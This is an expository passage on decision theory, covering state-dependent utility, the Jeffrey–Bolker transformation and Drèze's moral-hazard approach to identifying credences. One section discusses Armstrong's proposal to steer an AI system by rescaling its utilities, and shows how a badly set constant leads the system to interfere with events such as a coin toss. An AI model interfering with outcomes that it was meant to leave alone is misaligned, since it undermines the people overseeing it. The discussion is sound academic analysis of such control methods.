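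Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled by a small world of this kind, but he had no practical test for recognising one. The trader's choices do not provide one either, because we could equally treat euros as the detailed description. A prize of $100 would then be an act that yields €100 in state A and €50 in state B.

### A probability that need not be a belief

One response is to rely only on choices and accept that the resulting probability may not measure belief. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler 1991) weakens P4 so that it applies only within certain groups of states. In its main example, a person who buys life insurance is more averse to risk in the states where he is dead. His bets can be compared if they all concern states where he is alive, or all concern states where he is dead. These comparisons determine his credences within each group,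 but not how likely he thinks he is to die.

Karni and Schmeidler choose the unit of utility in each state by convention, so that a small gain over the person's present wealth has the same utility in every state. Only one set of probabilities is consistent with these units.

The convention's probabilities can predict choices even when they differ from a person's real credences, as the downhearted husband shows. His real credence that his wife will live is 0.5, but small gains and losses matter half as much to him if she dies, so the convention gives her survival a probability of 2/3. Suppose he can buy an investment that gains $1 if she lives and loses $1.50 if she dies. With his real credence, the average payout is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −$0.25, which suggests that he should refuse. But the investment's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.125, so he buys. With the conventional probability,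 the average payout is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1.5, or about $0.17, which correctly predicts that he buys.

This is useful to economists because some of their theorems involve an investor's probabilities. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1965 that a risk-averse investor will put some money into a risky asset exactly when its expected return is higher than that of a safe one. If utility depends on the state, the theorem has no definite meaning until we say which probabilities to use. It is true with the conventional ones, but Karni and Schmeidler say that these may not represent the investor's beliefs. The conventional probabilities can also change when his wealth changes, even though he has learned nothing about the states.

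### Asking about hypothetical lotteries

To find out what Mr Smith believes, we need a way to compare the value of money if his wife lives with its value if she dies. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, make this comparison by adding a second set of preferences. Their paper wasn't published in a journal until 2016.

The agent first ranks ordinary acts, whose results depend on the real, unknown state. He then ranks lotteries whose prizes each include a state, such as "$100 and she has died". The lottery specifies how likely each state is, so his own opinion about the operation does not affect this ranking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method then measures the utility of every combination of prize and state on a single scale.

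For the downhearted husband, let "$100 and she has lived" have utility 1 and "nothing and she has died" have utility 0. Suppose he makes two comparisons:

- He is indifferent between "nothing and she has lived" and a lottery that gives the worst combination with a chance of two in a million, and otherwise the best.
- He is indifferent between "$100 and she has died" and a lottery that gives the best combination with a chance of one in a million, and otherwise the worst.

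Adding $100 is therefore worth two millionths if she lives and one millionth if she dies. His ordinary bets show that he would exchange $100 if she dies for $50 if she lives, so his credence multiplied by the utility of a given sum is twice as large for her survival as for her death. The utility of the money accounts for all of this difference, so his credences in her survival and her death must be equal, which is the right answer.

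The calculation relies on a consistency axiom that connects the two sets of preferences. Suppose two hypothetical lotteries differ only in what he receives if his wife dies. If he prefers one, he must also prefer the corresponding ordinary act, provided her death is not null. Karni and Schmeidler prove that an agent who satisfies this axiom and the usual ones has a single credence function, as long as in every state he prefers some prize to another.

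The devastated husband does not meet that last requirement, so his credences remain unknown. But the hypothetical lotteries show why he refuses to bet on his wife's death. An agent who thought her death impossible would still prefer "$100 and she has died" to "nothing and she has died". The husband would be indifferent between them, so the decision theorist would know not to infer from his refusal that he is certain she will live.

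In 1983, Karni and Schmeidler worked with Karl Vind on a version in which the agent only has to say which acts he would prefer if the states had particular probabilities. If the downhearted husband supposes that his wife has a one in three chance of living, he is indifferent between $100 if she lives and $100 if she dies, since 1/3 × 1 equals 2/3 × 1/2. This seems to show that money is worth half as much to him if she dies. But according to Baccelli, these preferences are not enough to identify his credences.

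But we can rescale hypothetical preferences too. Mr Smith may not have adopted the credence we asked him to suppose, and may instead have judged the bets as if her chances were even. His indifference would then mean that money is worth the same to him in both states, and we would wrongly conclude from his ordinary bets that he thinks she has a two in three chance of living. The 1980 method avoids this problem by having him compare lotteries that give the states different probabilities, and by requiring his preferences to follow those stated probabilities.

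Those comparisons are also the hardest to think of as choices. Karni and Schmeidler discuss a football fan deciding whether to watch a match in an open stadium or on television. He can easily say what he would do if the forecast gave a 15 per cent chance of rain. It is harder to imagine a situation in which he would choose between sitting in the stadium in the rain and sitting at home in sunshine. They reply that people sometimes choose between different probabilities, for example when a traveller cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land. But the traveller is influencing which state will be true, whereas Mr Smith cannot influence the outcome of his wife's operation.

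Baccelli specifies more exactly which preferences between hypothetical lotteries correspond to choices. If both lotteries give the states the same probabilities as the agent's real credences, the preference corresponds to an ordinary choice. If both use the same other probabilities, it corresponds to a choice the agent would make if he had those beliefs. If the two lotteries use different probabilities from each other, the preference corresponds to no choice, because an agent always acts on one set of beliefs. Karni and Schmeidler's method therefore includes pairs of options that are each possible but that no agent could choose between, whereas Savage's reply to Aumann involved options that are themselves impossible.

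Since the method relies on what Mr Smith says he would prefer, why not just ask him how likely his wife is to live? Baccelli answers that part of the evidence still comes from real choices, so the method finds the credences Mr Smith acts on. That is an advantage if people's stated opinions are poor guides to what they do. But an observer who distrusts what people say about probability has some reason to distrust what they say about imaginary lotteries.

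### Agents with more than one credence function

In 2015, Baccelli held that the problem arises in much the same way for theories other than expected utility. He later changed his mind, arguing in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that some agents who do not maximise expected utility reveal more about their beliefs than agents who do, even if they have no influence over the states.

In one rival theory, maxmin expected utility, the agent has a set of credence functions and rates each act by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it. Suppose the walker's credences in rain range from 0.4 to 0.6. She uses 0.4 to judge an act that turns out better for her in rain than in dry weather, and 0.6 to judge one that turns out better in dry weather.

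Now try to rescale her credences. We multiply every credence in rain by r and every credence in dry weather by d, then divide the utilities by the same factors. The new credences must still add up to 1, both when her credence in rain is 0.4 and when it is 0.6:

0.4 × r + 0.6 × d = 1

0.6 × r + 0.4 × d = 1

The only solution is r = d = 1, which changes nothing. If the walker had a single credence of 0.6 in rain, only the second equation would apply. It has infinitely many solutions. One is the pair r = 5/6 and d = 5/4, which makes her credences equal.

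Baccelli proves that no rescaling is possible if the set contains as many linearly independent credence functions (none is a weighted combination of the others) as there are states. A large set can still allow rescaling. In one of his examples with three states, all the credence functions make the third state three times as likely as the first, and differ only about the second. We can then multiply the credence of the first state by 2 and that of the third by 2/3 in every function. The credences in each function still add up to 1, but the first and third states are now equally likely.

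The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent gives every state some credence, and that utility depends on the state in the same way for every act. Without the second assumption, we could choose different factors for each act and the problem would return. Baccelli considers this assumption weaker than Savage's, since it allows a prize to be worth more in one state than in another. But he admits that it is of the same kind, because choices cannot confirm it.

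Baccelli's result does not help with agents who maximise expected utility, and many decision theorists think a rational agent would do so. Also, even where an agent's choices fit only one set of credence functions, that set may describe the agent's attitude to uncertainty as well as its beliefs. A walker who judges acts by credences in rain from 0.4 to 0.6 may be unsure how likely rain is, or she may have a fairly definite opinion and be cautious about relying on it. Baccelli acknowledges that the sets inferred from choices seem to combine the two.

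## Mixing credence and desirability in Jeffrey's theory

Savage's theory requires Mr Smith to rank acts that nobody could offer him, such as one that yields "$50 and his wife has lived" in states where she has died. In his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, Richard Jeffrey avoids such acts by treating acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, such as "I take the umbrella", "it rains" and "I get wet". Statewise rescaling no longer works in this theory, but credence can still be traded for value in another way.

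### Ranking pieces of news

Someone who ranks propositions is ranking pieces of news. Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, describe a researcher, Eve, who has just submitted a paper to a journal. She would most like news of an acceptance, then of a request for revision, then of a rejection. She may also prefer to learn that the editor handling the paper is Alice rather than Bob, if she thinks Alice accepts more papers. She can no longer influence any of this, so these preferences are not choices between options open to her.

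The desirability of a proposition A, written V(A), is the expected utility of the world on the supposition that A is true. If there are finitely many possible worlds, each with a credence P(w) and a utility u(w), then:

V(A) = (sum over all worlds w where A is true of P(w) × u(w)) / P(A)

So P(A) × V(A) equals the sum in brackets. If A and B cannot both be true, no world counts towards both of their sums, so the sum for "A or B" is the sum for A plus the sum for B. The credence in "A or B" is likewise P(A) + P(B). Dividing one by the other gives the averaging rule:

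V(A or B) = (P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, applies the rule to one of Savage's examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp. If a swim without cramp has desirability 10, a swim with cramp has −20, and the credence in cramp given a swim is 0.1, then the swim has desirability 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The −20 is also an average, because a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown. The formal version of Jeffrey's theory assumes that every proposition divides further in this way, so no outcome has a value independent of the agent's credences. The derivation above uses possible worlds only for convenience.

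Jeffrey assigns zero desirability to a tautology, a proposition that must be true, such as "it rains or it does not". Good news then has positive desirability and bad news negative. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, treats this zero point as a convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Statewise rescaling fails here because of the division by P(A). The expected utility of one of Savage's acts depends on credences only through their products with utilities, but the desirability of a proposition also depends on the proposition's own credence. Suppose Eve prefers acceptance to revision and revision to rejection, but would rather hear "revision or rejection" than "acceptance or rejection". She must then think revision more likely than acceptance. Otherwise acceptance, the better result, would have at least as much weight against rejection as revision does,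 and she would rather hear "acceptance or rejection".

Adding a constant to every utility in one state also matters in Jeffrey's theory. Adding a positive constant to every utility in the rain state did not change the walker's choices, but it would make rain more desirable.

### Bolker's conditions

Bolker presented the theorem behind Jeffrey's theory to philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). The theorem identifies which rankings of propositions fit some credence function and some desirability function. As Broome explains, the ranking must cover every proposition except contradictions, and it must be transitive and, in a technical sense, continuous. It must also satisfy two axioms specific to the theory.

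The averaging axiom applies to incompatible propositions A and B. If one is better than the other, "A or B" ranks between them, and if they are equally good, "A or B" is as good as each. The axiom is weaker than its counterpart in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, which covers mixtures of two prospects in any proportion. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent's credences fix the proportions.

The impartiality axiom concerns a test for equal credence. Suppose rejection by Alice and rejection by Bob are equally bad news for Eve, but she would rather hear "accepted, or rejected by Alice" than "accepted, or rejected by Bob". She must think rejection by Bob is more likely, because the report is worse news when the rejection it mentions is more likely. If she is indifferent between the two reports, she must think the two rejections are equally likely. The axiom requires this test to give the same answer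 if we replace acceptance with any other proposition that is incompatible with both rejections and better or worse than they are.

Broome finds it unsatisfactory that this explanation relies on the averaging rule, which the axioms are supposed to establish. He adds that Savage's axiom P4 has the same fault, since its justification also assumes expected utility.

In Jeffrey's theory, agents do not have to consider gambles that they think are impossible. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that results in nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it does not. Savage's theory would include this act, but in Jeffrey's theory, an agent who thinks that rain could not have such effects never has to rank it.

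But the theory gives agents credences about their own acts. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that such credences make no sense. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) report in *Notes to Decision Theory* that James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that these credences are meaningful and that agents often need them to deliberate.

### The transformation

Suppose the pair P and V fits an agent's ranking. We can make a new pair from any four numbers a, b, c and d that meet the conditions below:

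P′(A) = P(A) × (c × V(A) + d)

V′(A) = (a × V(A) + b) / (c × V(A) + d)

The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation must meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive. Second, c × V(A) + d must be positive for every proposition A, so that no credence becomes zero or negative. Third, c × V(A) + d must equal 1 when A is a tautology, so that the new credences are on the usual scale.

To see that the new pair obeys the rules, let Q(A) = P(A) × V(A). Then P′ = cQ + dP, and P′ × V′ = aQ + bP. Both P and Q add up over incompatible propositions, so these combinations do too. P′ is therefore a proper credence function, and V′ follows the averaging rule with P′ as the weights.

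The ranking also stays the same. For any two propositions A and B, putting the two fractions over a common denominator gives:

V′(A) − V′(B) = (ad − bc) × (V(A) − V(B)) / ((c × V(A) + d) × (c × V(B) + d))

Everything on the right except V(A) − V(B) is positive. So V′(A) is greater than V′(B) exactly when V(A) is greater than V(B).

If c is zero, the credences do not change and the desirabilities get only a new zero and unit. If c is positive, good news becomes more likely and bad news less likely, and the desirabilities change to compensate. Bolker also proved that two pairs fit the same ranking only if a transformation of this kind connects them. Broome simplifies the formulas by giving tautologies a desirability of zero both before and after the change. This makes b = 0 and d = 1, so a only sets the unit, and c alone determines how much credence we exchange for value.

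We have much less freedom here than in statewise rescaling, where we can choose a separate factor for every state. The value of c determines every factor, and equally desirable propositions have the same one. The ranking therefore fixes the ratio of Eve's credences in a rejection by Alice and a rejection by Bob. It also fixes her exact credence in any proposition that is neither good nor bad news. But it does not fix the ratio of her credences in an acceptance and a rejection.

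### Propositions as arrows

We can picture the transformation by drawing each proposition as an arrow from the origin of a graph. The arrow for A ends P(A) units to the right and P(A) × V(A) units up, or down if A is bad news. If A and B are incompatible, adding their arrows tip to tail gives the arrow for "A or B", because both coordinates add. The slope of A's arrow is its height divided by its width, which is V(A), so the agent prefers the proposition whose arrow has the greater slope.

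The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation stretches, slants or rotates the whole graph. An arrow that was the sum of two others still is. Because ad − bc is positive, the graph does not flip over, so the slopes keep their order. Because c × V + d is positive, every arrow still points to the right. Within these limits, the ranking does not determine which direction on the graph represents credence alone.

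### Two paths

Suppose a traveller at a fork does not know which of two equally likely worlds she is in. In the first, the left path leads to a splendid city and the right path to bandits. In the second, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. She has not decided which way to go and thinks she is equally likely to take either path, whichever world she is in. The table shows her original credences and desirabilities, followed by the new ones when a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1.

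| | Credence | Desirability | New credence | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, first world | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| Left, second world | 1/4 | −1/2 | 3/16 | −2/3 |
| Right, first world | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |
| Right, second world | 1/4 | 1/2 | 5/16 | 2/5 |
| Left | 1/2 | 1/4 | 9/16 | 2/9 |
| Right | 1/2 | −1/4 | 7/16 | −2/7 |

On the graph, each arrow keeps its height, and its tip moves right by half that height, or left if the arrow points down.

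The traveller's credence in the first world is originally one half whichever way she goes. Under the new pair, it is 3/8 divided by 9/16, or 2/3, if she goes left, and 1/8 divided by 7/16, or 2/7, if she goes right, so going left is now evidence that she is in the first world. Left is still the better option, with a desirability of 2/9 against −2/7. The two pairs would also still agree if she conditioned both on the same evidence.

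In both worlds, the new pair also widens the desirability gap between the paths, from 2 to about 2.67 in the first and from 1 to about 1.07 in the second.

The size of the change has limits. The best and worst combinations have desirabilities of 1 and −1, so c must lie between −1 and 1 to keep every credence positive. Within that range, the traveller's credence in the first world if she goes left can be anything between 0 and 0.8. (With only four combinations to compare, some other pairs would fit her ranking too. Bolker's theorem excludes them only if each combination divides into ever finer propositions.)

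### Optimism and contentment

Samet and Schmeidler describe this freedom in psychological terms. Their model has finitely many outcomes, such as acceptance, revision and rejection, and the pairs of probability and utility that fit a ranking form a line. Moving along the line in one direction makes the agent more optimistic, because the better of any two outcomes becomes more likely relative to the worse. It also makes her more content, because the gains near the top of the scale shrink relative to those lower down. Samet and Schmeidler note that the logician Kurt Gödel had suggested to Jeffrey a similar structure.

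Applied to Eve, their numerical example compares these two pairs:

| | Rejection | Revision | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence, first pair | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Utility, first pair | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Credence, second pair | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Utility, second pair | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |

Under the first pair, "accepted or rejected" has a desirability of 1/2, the same as a revision. Under the second, it has a desirability of 1/2 divided by 2/3, or 3/4, which is again the same as a revision. The second pair describes a more optimistic Eve, who thinks acceptance is three times as likely as rejection. But she also finds a revision more desirable, so she ranks the news in the same order as she would under the first pair.

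These rankings all concern one act, submitting the paper to a particular journal. Samet and Schmeidler prove that only one pair of credences and utilities fits, up to the choice of zero and unit for utility, if we also know how Eve would rank news after other acts and her rankings are suitably consistent. In particular, her judgements of which events are more likely must not depend on the act. An optimistic description of Eve would violate this requirement, because it would have to give her a higher credence that Alice is the editor after an act where that leads to acceptance than after one where it leads to rejection.

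This result needs a very large set of acts, including every assignment of outcomes to states in which each outcome has some chance of occurring. Broome reports that Bolker and Jeffrey gave a similar explanation for the difference between their theory and others. The other theories determine credences more tightly because they use preferences among more gambles, including gambles that may be causally impossible.

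### When the agent follows a causal rule

An agent who follows Jeffrey's rule picks the act with the highest desirability, and so treats her own act as evidence about the world. Broome illustrates the usual objection with a game between twins. You and your twin can each be nice or nasty. You get 5 each if you are both nice and 1 each if you are both nasty. If only one is nasty, the nasty one gets 7 and the other gets nothing.

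You and your twin think alike, so your acting nice is evidence that she will too. This makes the desirability of acting nice close to 5 and the desirability of acting nasty close to 1. But your act doesn't influence hers, and whatever she does, you get more by acting nasty. Broome accepts this objection to Jeffrey's theory as a guide to decisions, but he defends the theory as a theory of value, since learning that you were going to act nice would be good news.

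Causal decision theorists want an agent to consider what her act would cause, not what it would be evidence for. If her act does not affect which world she is in, a simple causal rule weights each act's results by her unconditional credences in the worlds. This rule agrees with Jeffrey's when act and world are independent, as they originally are for the traveller. But the Jeffrey–Bolker transformation can make them correlated, and the two rules may then disagree.

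Suppose a risky act is worth 1 in a good world and −0.9 in a bad one, while a safe act is worth 0 in both. The worlds are equally likely, the agent's credence in each act is one half, and act and world are independent. Both rules give the risky act a value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.05, so both rank it above the safe act.

Now apply the transformation with the same four numbers as before. The desirabilities of the risky act's results become 0.667 and −1.636, and the safe act's stay at 0. The new credences add up to 1.0125, so we divide them all by that number, which does not affect the desirabilities. The agent's credence in the good world is now 0.732 if she takes the risky act, 0.5 if she takes the safe one, and 0.617 overall. The two rules give the risky act these values:

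Jeffrey's rule: 0.732 × 0.667 − 0.268 × 1.636 = 0.05

Causal rule: 0.617 × 0.667 − 0.383 × 1.636 = −0.21

An agent who follows Jeffrey's rule still takes the risky act, but one who follows the causal rule switches to the safe act.

A defender of the transformation can reply that we transformed the wrong credences. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* distinguishes Jeffrey's framework from the rule for choosing, and notes that the framework can accommodate causal rules. Schwarz explains that these rules use credences on the supposition that the agent performs an act, where we suppose the act to consider what would happen, without treating it as evidence. If we transform those credences separately for each act, the credence in the good world is 0.732 when we suppose the risky act and 0.5 when we suppose the safe one. The causal rule then gives the risky act a value of 0.05 again.

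This reply restores the agent's choice, but a causal decision theorist would take the difference between 0.732 and 0.5 to mean that the agent thinks her act influences which world she is in, a belief she did not originally have.

### Is it only a mathematical trick?

A sceptic may think the result trivial, because we can write any ranking as a ratio of two quantities in many ways, and calling the denominator "probability" does not make it a belief. It would then be no surprise that we can change both and keep the ranking.

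But most changes to the numbers do not work. Cubing every desirability preserves the ranking, but Bolker's theorem implies that no credence function would make the cubed numbers obey the averaging rule. The denominator has to behave like a probability, and the ranking determines everything about it except the choice of c.

However, the sceptic is right that a credence function can fit the agent's ranking without being the agent's own. The traveller would probably deny that going left is evidence about which world she is in. A realist therefore needs something besides the ranking to decide between the two descriptions.

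### Desirability without limits

A ranking fixes the credences uniquely when desirability has no upper or lower bound. If c were positive, c × V + d would be negative for a sufficiently bad proposition, and if c were negative, it would be negative for a sufficiently good one. Neither is allowed, so c must be zero.

Desirability must be unlimited in both directions for this to work. If it has a lower limit of −1 but no upper limit, c can still be 0.5, and the new desirabilities run from −2 to just below 2. Broome therefore observes that a scale with no upper limit need not mean that anything is extremely desirable.

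Other theories exclude unlimited utilities, because an agent could combine prizes of ever greater utility into a gamble of infinite value. Jeffrey's theory allows them, since it does not let us assign whatever probabilities we like to the prizes. But it is hard to tell from an agent's preferences whether the utilities are unlimited. If they are, no proposition is best or worst, but Broome points out that this can also be true when utilities are limited. Jeffrey found a condition that distinguishes the two cases, though Broome calls it "intuitively opaque".

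### Adding judgements of likelihood

We can also find a single credence function by asking the agent which propositions she thinks more likely. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, starts with the agent's rankings of propositions by likelihood and by preference, under various suppositions. If the rankings meet his conditions, they fit exactly one credence function and a desirability function that is unique except for its zero and unit. The theorem applies to Jeffrey's rule and to causal rules, depending on which kind of supposition we use.

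The traveller example shows why the extra ranking helps. She thinks "left, first world" and "right, first world" are equally likely, but under the transformed pair, "left, first world" is three times as likely as "right, first world". Whenever two propositions are equally likely but not equally desirable, any nonzero c makes one more likely than the other. Steele and Stefánsson cite a more general result that Villegas proved in 1964. If two probability functions rank all the propositions in a domain like Bolker's in the same order, they must be identical.

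Joyce defends the second ranking because he thinks it is a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire, partly because theorists who try have to make implausibly strong assumptions about preferences. For example, Peter Fishburn's theory of conditional utility requires acts that could compensate for anything, including one that would leave a person indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes and a thousand years of peace and prosperity.

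### Preferences about conditionals

In *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, Bradley (2006) still starts only from preferences, but he lets the agent rank conditional prospects, such as a trip to the seaside being cancelled if it rains, as well as facts, such as rain tomorrow. He proves that if these preferences meet his conditions, they fit only one credence function, and that the desirabilities are unique apart from their scale.

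With the desirability of a tautology at zero, his rule for a prospect that yields Y if X is true and Z if it is not is:

V(Y if X, and Z if not X) = P(X) × V(X and Y) + P(not X) × V(not X and Z)

The weights are the agent's credences in X and its negation, as in Savage's theory. But the rule uses the desirability of X and Y together, so a prize can be worth more in one state than in another.

One prospect is that the traveller goes left if she is in the first world and also goes left if she is in the second. With her original credences, its desirability is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as that of going left. Under the transformed pair, her credence in each world is still one half, so the prospect's desirability is 0.5 × 2/3 − 0.5 × 2/3 = 0, while that of going left is 2/9. She is therefore indifferent between the two under the original pair but prefers simply going left under the transformed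 pair, so her preference between them would rule out one of the pairs.

It is hard to say what kind of thing a conditional prospect is. Bradley accepts Ernest Adams' thesis that a rational agent's credence in "Y if X" equals her credence in Y given X. David Lewis and others proved that this cannot hold in general if conditionals are ordinary propositions whose credences obey the rules of probability. Many philosophers conclude that the thesis is false, but Bradley keeps it and gives up the assumption that conditionals obey the same logic as ordinary propositions.

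## When the agent can influence which state is true

Statewise rescaling can change an agent's decisions when its acts influence which state is true. For example, a founder who works harder makes her venture more likely to succeed. The walker, however, has the same credence in rain whichever act she considers, because carrying an umbrella does not change the weather.

### Where to measure utility from

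Armstrong proposed making an AI system act as if an event X were more likely by doubling the system's utilities in the case where X happens. Suppose X and not-X are each worth 10 to the system, and it can make X more likely without losing any utility. If we doubled its odds for X and left its utilities alone, it would have no reason to interfere, because it would expect 10 either way. If we double its utilities in X instead, X is worth 20 and not-X only 10, so the system works to bring X about.

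This happens because a utility scale has no natural zero. If we set the zero at 10 before doubling, X and not-X are both worth 0, and the system stays indifferent. If we set it at 15, both are worth −5, doubling makes X worth −10, and the system tries to prevent X. *Utility vs Probability* explains that the choice of zero doesn't matter when the system can't affect X, because only the differences in utility between acts within X then matter, and they double wherever we set the zero.

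Armstrong's remedy is to add a constant to the utilities in X so that X and not-X have the same expected utility. The right constant depends on what the system believes. Suppose not-X is worth 10, and X leads to a result worth either 20 or 0. If the system thinks these two results are equally likely, X is worth 10. Doubling the utilities in X makes it worth 20, so we have to subtract 10 to match not-X. If the system has a credence of 3/4 in the better result, X is worth 15. Doubling makes it worth 30, so we have to subtract 20. Someone who doesn't know the system's credences can therefore double its utilities but can't work out the constant.

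The constant also has a different effect from a change in belief. In the case where X is worth 15, the constant removes the system's preference for bringing X about, whereas a system with doubled odds and its old utilities would still try to do so.

Even a correct constant may stop working before X is settled. In Armstrong's example, someone the system dislikes is going to bet on a coin toss. Suppose the system gets 10 if he loses and 0 if he wins, and assigns equal probability to his betting on heads or tails. Heads and tails then each have an expected utility of 5, and they still do if we double the utilities for heads and subtract 5. But once he has bet on heads, heads is worth 2 × 0 − 5 = −5 and tails is worth 10, so the system would interfere with the coin if it could. To prevent this, we would need a separate constant for each way that events might unfold before the toss.

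### Why the factors stop cancelling

When we doubled the odds of X earlier, we divided every act's result by the same number, 2 × P(X) + P(not X). But if the credence in X is 0.5 given one act and 0.6 given another, the divisors are 1.5 and 1.6, and dividing by them can change how the acts rank.

Statewise rescaling has the same problem. Suppose the founder's credences in success and failure are 0.5 and 0.5 if she makes an ordinary effort, and 0.6 and 0.4 if she makes an extra one. To describe her as more confident, with credences of 0.8 and 0.2 for ordinary effort, we multiply her credence in success by 1.6 and in failure by 0.4. The same factors turn the credences for extra effort into 0.96 and 0.16, which add up to 1.12 instead of 1.

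We could divide these by 1.12, which gives about 0.857 and 0.143, but then her decision may change. Suppose success is worth 10 to her, failure is worth 5, and effort costs nothing. With the original pair, the two options have these expected utilities:

Ordinary effort: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5

Extra effort: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8

Rescaling makes success worth 10/1.6 = 6.25 and failure worth 5/0.4 = 12.5:

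Ordinary effort: 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 12.5 = 7.5

Extra effort: 0.857 × 6.25 + 0.143 × 12.5 = 7.14

The original founder makes the extra effort, but the rescaled founder does not, because she would rather fail, even though she is confident of success. Here too, the result depends on the zero point of the utility scale. If failure had been worth 0, rescaling would have left it at 0, and extra effort would still have come out ahead, by 5.36 to 5.

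Other factors would not help because, as with the walker whose credences in rain ranged from 0.4 to 0.6, only factors of 1 keep both sets of credences adding up to 1. An observer could still use different factors for each level of effort, but a success would then have one utility after ordinary effort and another after extra effort. Baccelli considers acts that are bets, and sees no clear interpretation for utilities that vary with the act in this way. When the acts are levels of effort, there is a clear interpretation, since a founder may enjoy success more if she worked for it.

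### Drèze's archer

Jacques Drèze, the economist who published Aumann's letter to Savage, reasoned that if influence rules out the rescaled descriptions, an agent's choices should reveal more about her credences when she can influence which state is true. He developed the idea in his 1958 doctoral thesis and called such cases "moral hazard", a term from insurance. Someone who insures a house for more than it is worth may become careless about fire, or even start one.

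Drèze (1987), in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, gives the example of an archer about to compete at the Olympics. She doesn't mind whether she bets $100 on winning, on losing or on a coin landing heads. With $100,000 at stake, she might no longer be indifferent. If she had bet on losing, she might miss on purpose to collect the money. Winning might also turn her from a contented sports teacher into a rich maker of sports equipment, with a different attitude to money.

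Drèze has a test for whether the agent can influence the state. We tell the archer that a fair coin will decide whether she gets the $100,000 for winning the contest or for losing it, and ask whether she cares if we toss it before or after the contest. If she insists that we toss it before, she presumably means to aim accordingly. Suppose she cares only about the prize and can give herself any chance of winning up to 0.6. With an early toss, she has a 0.6 chance of the prize if it is for winning, and can be certain of it if it is for losing, because she can lose on purpose. Her overall chance is therefore 0.8. With a late toss, her chance is 0.5 however she shoots.

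An agent's influence over the state can also show in her preferences between bets. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, describes a manager who alone decides whether to promote an employee. If she receives $50 when there is no promotion, she prefers receiving $100 to nothing when there is one. But if she receives $100 when there is no promotion, she does not care whether a promotion would bring her $50 or nothing, because she will not promote the employee. The promotion looks like a null event in the second pair of bets but not in the first, which violates Savage's axiom P3.

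A standard version of Savage's theorem requires the agent to be indifferent to the timing of the toss. As Drèze (2005) explains in *Nested Identification of Subjective Probabilities*, his own theory assumes only that information never has negative value, so the archer may prefer an early toss but never a late one. With his other axioms, this implies that she acts as if she had a set of credence functions, which we can read as the results of her different possible actions. She values each bet at the highest expected utility that any function in the set gives it. The theory does not cover an archer who dislikes the effort itself, or a nervous one who shoots worse as the stakes rise.

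### How influence reveals a credence

That version of the theory assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state. In *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, Drèze and Rustichini (2000) drop this assumption and report that the agent's choices still fit only one set of credence functions if the set is varied enough. In a later paper, Drèze lets the observer see what the agent does, which makes the reason clearer.

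Suppose training raises the archer's credence in winning from 0.5 to 0.6. Since winning would make her rich, an extra dollar is worth 1 unit of utility to her if she wins and 2 if she loses. The observer knows none of these numbers. He looks for a bonus that is equally attractive to her whether or not she trains, and finds that $200 for a win together with $100 for a loss will do:

Without training: 0.5 × 200 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 × 2 = 200

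With training: 0.6 × 200 × 1 + 0.4 × 100 × 2 = 200

If the bonus were worth more to her in one state than in the other, training would change its value by making one state more likely. So $200 must be worth as much to her when she wins as $100 is when she loses. The observer sees from her ordinary bets that, when she hasn't trained, she is indifferent between a bet that pays $200 if she wins and one that pays $100 if she loses, so her credence in winning must be one half.

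To test whether training changes what the bonus is worth to the archer, Drèze compares two lotteries. In the first, there is an even chance that she trains and has the bonus, or that she does not train and has no bonus. In the second, there is an even chance that she has the bonus but does not train, or that she trains but has no bonus. She trains with probability one half in both, so the disutility of training cancels out. She is indifferent between the lotteries exactly when training does not change what the bonus is worth to her. The method assumes that, once it is known whether she has won, training does not affect the value of money to her.

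*Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?* (Grant and Karni 2002) shows that someone who ascribes the wrong credences and utilities to an agent may write a contract that leads the agent to act against that person's interests. Suppose a sponsor assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the archer whether she wins or loses. From her bets, he infers that her credence in winning is 1/3 without training and 3/7 with it. He also knows that a guaranteed dollar is worth 1.5 units to her when she hasn't trained. He therefore expects a $100 bonus for winning to make training more attractive by (3/7 − 1/3) × 150, or about 14 units. The true figure is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If training would otherwise leave her 12 units worse off, he will offer the bonus expecting her to train, but she won't.

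### Can anything else reveal it?

Baccelli quotes a stronger claim from the published version of Drèze and Rustichini's survey, that choices can separate credences from state-dependent utilities only as far as the agent can influence the states. Drèze acknowledged in 1961 that this sounds paradoxical, since an event would have a precise subjective probability only if the agent chose that probability. He also acknowledged that his method is no use for events like the weather. It would not help in Mrs Smith's case either, because her husband cannot influence her operation.

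Baccelli replies that the method works because the agent's credences vary from act to act, and that influence is only one possible reason they vary. The walker who judged each act by the least favourable of several credences in rain had no influence over the weather, yet her choices ruled out rescaling. The same is true of an optimist who judges each bet by the most favourable credence function in a set. This optimist makes the same choices as Drèze's agent, so Drèze's theorem does not require influence.

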